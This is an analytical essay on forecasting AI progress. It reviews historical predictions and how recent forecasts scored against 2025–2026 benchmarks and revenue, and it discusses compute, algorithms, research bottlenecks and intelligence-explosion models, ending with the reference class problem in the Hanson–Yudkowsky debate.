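In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

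IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. AI had clearly fulfilled the theorem prediction by 2026, though some people would argue for an earlier date. The other two predictions are too vague to score.

Simon went further in 1960, writing that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many AI forecasts to their original sources, notes that people usually quote this one without its context. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. His date was far too early, but he did foresee that some manual work would be among the last to be automated.

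Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That deadline passed in the 1990s. In 1970, Life magazine reported that Minsky had predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many other errors.

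Famous quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* lists six public predictions from before 1980, all for dates less than 30 years away. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Most of these forecasts were still too early, but less so than Simon's.

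AI Impacts also points out that forecasts of early dates are the first to be proven wrong. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 1990 failed decades ago, but a prediction of 2070 made the same year can't have failed yet. A list of failed forecasts will therefore overrepresent optimistic ones.

### Dates based on the brain

Some later forecasters tried to use the trend in chips to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how much computation the brain performs and worked out when a computer that powerful would become affordable. Moravec, whose dates for household robots were too early, was one of the first to use this method.

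Moravec's 1988 forecast for 2010 was about hardware, though people often describe it as a prediction of human-level AI that he later moved to 2040. He put the brain's power at 10 trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. The 2040 date, from Moravec's article *Rise of the Robots*, was for a machine with human intellect that could also move around freely, so it required a body as well as software.

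The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine of the required power for about $6 million. But nobody knew how to make it think like a person, and Moravec had meanwhile raised the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) also explains why better chips did so little for AI before 1990. For some 35 years, the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions per second, because the researchers used the enormous improvement in chips to get cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A forecaster who expected AI to advance as fast as chips would have been wrong, even though the trend in chips held. Moravec argues that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster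 hardware. If so, the trend in chips matters to AI only when someone pays for more computation, as AI companies now do.

Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. It is too early to score these forecasts, but they look far more plausible now than they did then.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as the brain, allowing for cheaper chips, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was 2050, but her inputs are now outdated. Tom Davidson later used the same method to build a model that gave 2040. Computation has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer figures for both, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The estimates of the measurable inputs turned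 out to be too cautious. Nobody has tested the models' assumption about how much computation human-level AI needs.

### How recent forecasts scored

Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

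Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (the current rate of sales, extended over a year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was already $100 billion in July.

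Forecasters who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of whom were recruited through the newsletter AI Digest and its social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right.

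Even this group expected AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 to be only about half of what it was. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

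The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. The small number of problems weakens this evidence, since GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

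In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours an expert would need. The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to first outperform most professionals at almost all non-physical work in 2050, assuming it does so this century.

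The Forecasting Research Institute also scored an older tournament, from 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate technology and weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On average, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

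### Sorting the misses

The table compares median forecasts with outcomes. The last two rows come from the 2022 tournament and concern physical technologies unrelated to AI.

| Quantity and date | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
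| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% | Too optimistic |
| Computer use (OSWorld), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% | Too cautious |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% | Too cautious |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Panel experts | 14% | At least 33% | Too cautious |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too cautious |
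| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too cautious |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | Superforecasters | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Too optimistic |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | Superforecasters | 0.32 million tons | 0.01 million tons | Too optimistic |

Benchmark forecasts ranged from accurate to much too cautious, except for one that was modestly too optimistic. Revenue forecasts were more consistently too low. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

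Forecasts of computing capacity have been closer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write and found that computing had grown mostly on schedule, although they doubted that any company had carried out a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The largest data centers have opened months late, but these delays have not yet put total capacity far behind the scenario's fast schedule. It is too early to check longer forecasts, such as the institute's median expert forecast that the world's largest data centers will have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

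Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress overall was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The forecasters slightly underestimated its use, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. Some well-known individuals greatly overestimated how soon AI would do human work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code and agents would join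 the workforce in 2025. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The largest miss was in science. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so this miss does not show that forecasts for biology or materials science are also too cautious.

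### Cautious about software, optimistic about machines?

The 2022 tournament gives the best direct evidence that forecasters err in opposite directions on AI and physical technology, because the same superforecasters answered questions about both. They thought the AI results that occurred were unlikely, but expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. The climate experts expected 60 times as much.

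Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split between software and physical tasks. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI could write simple algorithms in Python in 2021, five years earlier than researchers had expected, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years earlier than expected. Researchers had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about mid-2021, but it still could not when the article appeared. Home robots and driverless cars also missed their forecast dates.

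The evidence is too limited and mixed to turn this into a rule. Hydrogen and carbon capture are only two technologies, both dependent on government support, and official forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction. Simon's forecasts were about software and were still decades too early. No one has scored a large set of recent forecasts about AI's effects on factories, farms or building sites, where the physical milestone will be met or missed.

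A better explanation for the change since Simon's time may be that benchmarks now give AI forecasters trends to extend, as Kahn and Wiener had for computing in 1967. Simon and Newell had no such trends and could only guess. Many recent forecasters have lost accuracy by doubting the trend. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

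In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and even the group's median did not clearly beat it. The formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. It also requires a measured trend, and no benchmark measures all the work an accountant or a lawyer does, so setting a date for the software milestone still takes some of the guesswork that misled Simon.

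### Why the recent record may exaggerate the caution

Most of these results come from about two years, and they are not independent. A single improvement in how companies train models can raise revenue as well as scores in mathematics, programming and computer use. If progress had slowed in 2025, many of the same forecasts would have been too optimistic.

Scoring forecasts before their end dates also tends to find the ones that were too low first. A forecast of revenue for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July, but it cannot prove too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high. This bias is the reverse of the problem AI Impacts found with old predictions. Benchmark records have a similar bias, since the best score can rise but not fall.

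Benchmark scores can also rise faster than usefulness. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise their company's results on SWE-bench Verified, and that the tasks in RE-Bench are much tidier than real AI research, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel. A forecast that underestimated a benchmark score may therefore have been roughly right about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

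Revenue suggests that AI became useful faster than most people expected. This evidence is harder to dismiss than test scores, because customers do not pay for test scores. But revenue measures spending, and a firm can spend a great deal on AI before its output rises.

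## Which parts of AI progress depend on construction, and how much do they hold back the rest?

Delays in building data centers and connecting them to the grid slow AI progress only to the extent that it depends on having more chips. Better chips and more efficient algorithms have also improved AI, and neither directly requires many new buildings. Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving as fast if construction stalled.

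### Spending, chips and algorithms

Effective compute is the amount of computation developers use, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The amount of computation depends on how much they spend and how much each dollar buys, so:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach interactive model*, uses the same inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Computation per dollar rises by about 50% a year, so spending must have grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table compares the factors on a logarithmic scale, using the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

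| Factor | Yearly growth | Share of total growth | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.3-fold | 35% | More chips, data centers and power |
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | 12% | Better chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 53% | Researchers, data and experiments |
| Effective compute | 30-fold | 100% | All of these |

Only growth in spending directly requires new data centers and power. Companies can install better chips in existing data centers if the cooling and power supply are adequate.

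The split is rough, partly because "algorithmic efficiency" includes the effect of better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. The rate also depends on what researchers measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, algorithms would account for 37% of the growth and spending for 47%.

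Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in capabilities have come mainly from algorithmic progress, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the computation that xAI used for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

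These figures cover only the run that produced each model, not the experiments Anthropic used to work out what to train. Kaplan's two statements are therefore compatible if good algorithms come from experiments that use a lot of chips.

### What a construction slowdown would do

Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from larger numbers of chips, which need space and electricity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 65% more of its TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The increase in the number of chips accounts for about 70% of that growth, and better chips account for the rest.

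Construction limits some uses of AI less than others. According to Epoch AI, computation grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold thanks to better memory and communication between chips. A forecast based only on computation would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of about 1.8.

The largest training runs also have some protection from construction delays, because companies could keep them on schedule by taking chips from other work, such as serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that one such run occupies only about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips. If training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year and the total stock of chips grew 2.3-fold a year, a single run would need all of them in roughly five to seven years.

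The table shows how effective compute would grow if construction did limit spending on training. In one column, algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. In the other, based on the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth. Percentages compare each case with the current pace on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth in spending | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow with compute |
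|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3.3-fold a year | 30-fold a year | 30-fold a year |
| Falls to 1.8-fold a year | 16-fold (82% of the pace) | 8-fold (63%) |
| Stops | 9-fold (65%) | 2.4-fold (25%) |

If spending stopped growing, progress that now takes a year would take about 18 months under one assumption about how algorithms improve and four years under the other. The choice between these assumptions therefore matters more to a forecaster than the exact length of a construction delay.

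### Do better algorithms need more computation?

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* considers where algorithmic progress might come from: theoretical insights that researchers can use immediately, ideas that work only once hardware is fast enough, or experiments that require a great deal of computation. In chess programs and some kinds of mathematical software, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. That would be an odd coincidence if algorithms came from insight alone, but it makes sense if faster hardware also leads to better algorithms. Epoch AI accepts this conclusion only tentatively.

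More direct evidence comes from the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared it with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient with about 10^15 operations and 28 times with 10^17. The experimenters extrapolated to 91 times for the amount of computation its inventors used in 2017. A researcher who could run only small experiments would have seen a useful improvement, but not a transformative one. This may also be why algorithmic efficiency has grown more slowly for models at the level of GPT-2 than for leading models.

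Those who think algorithms can improve without more chips reply that researchers can choose experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate from the results. They can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips because of export controls. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips could complete in about 12 days.

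In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated how much computation each took to develop. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirement doubled each year, much slower than the fivefold annual growth in computation used for training runs. Barnett concluded that limits on computation alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. However, the catalog includes only ideas that worked, so it omits the computation researchers used on failures.

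### Can researchers replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra research labor can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research can be done, however many people or AI systems work on it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include σ in a model of algorithmic progress:

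dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms, K is computation for research and L is research labor. F combines K and L, and σ determines how well one can replace the other. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured K in raw computation, σ was 2.58. Computation had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labor. But when they measured K as the number of experiments close in size to the latest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because models had grown so much, the cost of each of these experiments had risen faster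 than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that staff could not replace the experiments.

These results support opposite conclusions, and the data is too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies. They knew little about how much computation went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The data also ends before AI agents did much research.

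### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI published figures on its own researchers in September and November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the November report. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users. The increases since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents as well as gains in ability.

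Agents have clearly taken over some research labor, but it is harder to tell whether they reduce the need for chips. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This could be because agents helped set up more experiments, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

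Researchers seem to have had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's survey also suggests that compute was scarce. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep their agents, but only 30% of its compute.

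Outsiders cannot yet check how much faster research has become. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

### The bottleneck formula

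Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 20 of them go to training runs that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, it takes 8 days instead of 80, and the project takes 28. In general, if a share s of the work cannot go faster and the rest goes k times faster:

total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

For this project, s is 0.2 and k is 10, so the speed-up is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Even if the other work took no time, the training runs would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could not exceed 1/s, or 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

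| Share that cannot go faster (s) | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The share of work that stays slow soon matters more than the speed of the rest. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to programming. If half of a researcher's time goes to other tasks and those tasks are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. A company may still produce far more than twice as much code if coding becomes easy enough that its staff test ideas they would once have rejected.

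The formula can be too pessimistic because it treats the slow share as fixed. If researchers learned to get the same information from training runs half as long, the project would take 18 days, a speed-up of 5.6, which is above the formula's ceiling. AI might also learn to do the slow work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which k rises and research approaches the ceiling when AI systems only become more efficient. When they become more capable, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, so the ceiling rises too. The model covers shortages of human labor but deliberately leaves out shortages of chips for experiments.

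The formula can also be too optimistic. If agents proposed ten times as many experiments but the number of chips stayed the same, the experiments would queue for chips and the slow part of the work would take longer.

Using the formula also means taking a side in the dispute over substitution, because it is mathematically the same as Whitfill and Wu's F with a σ of 0.5. If σ were 1 or more, each further increase in k would bring a smaller gain, but there would be no ceiling.

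### Compute-centered forecasting

*AI in 2030* forecasts AI progress by extrapolating the growth of computation. The case for this is that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while methods have changed several times. The most valuable new algorithms have mostly been general ones that let developers use more computation. Once AI performance on a task begins to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably.

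If the trend in training computation continues, the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much computation to train as the leading models at the time of Epoch AI's study. The chips and buildings for one such model would cost about $200 billion. Training it would require gigawatts of power, but developers could divide the work among several sites, and Epoch AI expects all AI data centers together to use only 1–2% of the world's electricity. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, although nervous investors, strict regulation or shortages of chips and power could slow it.

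This method works only for tasks on which AI has already begun to improve, and Epoch AI says it cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. The study said, for example, that AI had improved little at proving substantial new theorems without help. AI has since proved such theorems, and in August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited it with a substantial research contribution. The method may therefore be more reliable as a minimum than as a best guess.

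On the compute-centered view, progress toward the software milestone should be steady for as long as companies can keep building, and physical change should come later. Drugs approved by 2030, for example, were already in development when Epoch AI wrote the study, so AI cannot have much effect on them unless the approval process changes.

### A feedback loop in software

Researchers at Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that progress could accelerate without any construction. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI systems that each do research as well as a human researcher. If these systems find a way to run on half the computation, the same chips can run 20,000 of them, which may find the next improvement sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this kind of feedback loop could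 compress years of progress into months or less, and that preliminary evidence suggests this is possible.

The loop accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, once AI can fully replace human researchers, the condition for this depends on σ. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

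According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. This is discouraging for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but the products of those industries did not do the research themselves, as AI might.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the loop's current strength, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which the best model had 166 points in September 2026. For progress to accelerate without more staff or compute, each additional point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. They think this effect has been growing, so the loop could become strong enough soon, although both numbers are very uncertain.

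Even a strong loop might not lead to the software milestone quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving its own algorithms without improving as fast at other valuable work. An AI system can test a faster training method in a few hours, but a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract was well written.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to the physical milestone. It predicts that rapid technological progress will cause an "industrial explosion", a sustained acceleration in industrial growth, although lags of a few years could delay its start. Its model of research effort gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7, based on labor's share of research spending, and physical inputs, such as laboratories, a weight of 0.3.

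This model has a σ of 1, so a lack of laboratories never puts a ceiling on research effort. If cognitive labor grew 1,000-fold and physical inputs stayed the same, research effort would grow 126-fold. Under the bottleneck formula with a slow share of 30%, the speed-up would be only 3.3-fold. The forecast of an industrial explosion therefore depends heavily on how well cognitive labor can replace experiments, which nobody has measured for a workforce of AI systems.

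### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so rapid progress in methods does not imply rapid economic change.

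Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned buildings and reorganized work around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes, and to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that AI has to learn some skills from use in the real world, which limits how fast developers can improve it.

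This argument is stronger for the physical milestone than for work that needs only a computer. Driverless cars spread slowly even after they could handle ordinary traffic. But the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. Mathematicians can adopt AI without anyone's permission and check its work themselves, which few hospitals or building firms can do. AI that does only desk work could still change the economy a great deal, since people can do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely from home.

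The three positions make the following predictions.

| Position | Software milestone | Physical milestone | Effect of slow construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centered forecasting | Steady progress as compute grows | Later, because experiments and approvals take time | Delays both |
| Software feedback loop | Could come suddenly, with existing chips | Could follow within years | Small at first, then large |
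| Slow diffusion | Gradual, with reliability lagging behind test scores | Takes decades | Smaller than the effect of slow adoption |

The positions differ most on the software milestone when construction is slow. Compute-centered forecasters would then expect AI to improve more slowly, while supporters of the software loop think it could still accelerate. The physical milestone would eventually depend on construction even with a very strong software loop, because AI systems that design better robots still need factories to build them.

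## How should a forecaster choose when several reference classes fit?

An AI campus with its own nuclear reactor would be both an IT project and a nuclear project. In Flyvbjerg's data, 18% of IT projects went at least 50% over budget, compared with 55% of nuclear plants. A forecaster could start from either figure, and the figures don't show which is better, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

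### The problem in its exact form

Suppose a new case belongs to two classes, A and B, and the forecaster wants the probability of an event E. Past cases give P(E|A) and P(E|B), the frequency of E in each class. The forecaster needs P(E|A and B), which these two frequencies do not determine. It may be higher or lower than both. For example, a project that combines a data center with a reactor might have problems that neither has alone. The forecaster could estimate P(E|A and B) from past projects that belong to both classes, but there may be none. Each detail added to the definition of a class makes its members more similar to the new case but leaves fewer of them, until only the new case remains.

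In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem also affects people who do not define probabilities as frequencies. On this view, a probability is always relative to some description of the case, so there may be no single correct chance that the campus will go over budget. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that people who make many predictions at once, such as insurers, can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across all of them. These tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as the arrival of advanced AI.

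The practical literature explains why to use a reference class more clearly than how to choose one. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people's forecasts are too optimistic because they tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), an earlier report for the US military, gives advice on choosing a class. A publisher predicting a novel's sales could compare it with all hardcover novels, with books on the same topic, or with the author's other books. The broadest class has the best statistics but may be too varied, while the author's own books may be too few to show the range of possible sales.

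Kahneman and Tversky also suggest changing the quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets are not. Once the forecaster has chosen a class, they recommend this correction:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

A forecaster can start from the class average and move toward their own prediction by a fraction ρ of the gap, where ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects 12,000 and ρ is 0.6, the estimate is 8,800. The procedure had not been tested systematically when it was proposed, but the formula shows that the choice of class matters most when ρ is low. Suppose a developer expects a 10% overrun, and the class average is 62% for buildings and 16% for fossil-fuel power plants. With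 a ρ of 0.8, the two classes give estimates of 20% and 11%. With a ρ of 0.2, they give 52% and 15%. Long-range forecasts of technology probably have a ρ closer to 0.2.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what resembles AI

Kahneman's textbook team had an obvious reference class, but AI forecasters have argued about which to use since at least 2005. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote on a mailing list that no past events were similar enough to support an outside view of when AI would arrive. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suggested collecting predictions of events that people had called unprecedented and counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that anyone who proposes such a class already has a good idea of what it will show, and might as well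 choose predictions by people whose names end in N.

In a reply also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) accepted that analysts can bias a result by dropping cases based on which conclusion they support. But he thought that detailed reasoning about a single case is so often bad that even a crude comparison with other cases usually improves on it, much as simple linear models often beat experts' intuition.

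In 2008 Hanson proposed a more specific class, the few times when growth had suddenly become much faster. The table uses the figures Yudkowsky later quoted, and the last column divides each doubling time by the next.

| Period of growth | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | Population | 230,000 years | 148-fold |
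| Farming | Population | 860 years | 267-fold |
| Industry | Economic output | 15 years | 57-fold |

Hanson extrapolated to a next period in which the economy would double every one to two weeks. Applying the three past speed-ups directly to a doubling time of 15 years gives 3 to 14 weeks, so people who accept this reference class can still disagree by a factor of about ten. The class also combines brain size, population and output, which may not grow for the same reasons.

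Yudkowsky made his fullest criticism in 2010, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Another writer had dismissed predictions of superhuman AI by classing them with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis" and offered another class, made up of the origin of life and the beginning of human design. That class implies that anyone who expects things to continue much as before will be far too cautious. Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterward that it resembled one of these precedents.

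Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for students predicting when they will finish an essay, because there are many past essays and they resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. The method's success there is not evidence that it works for a forecast based on four periods of growth. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes when forecasting AI, and to make only weak, vague predictions.

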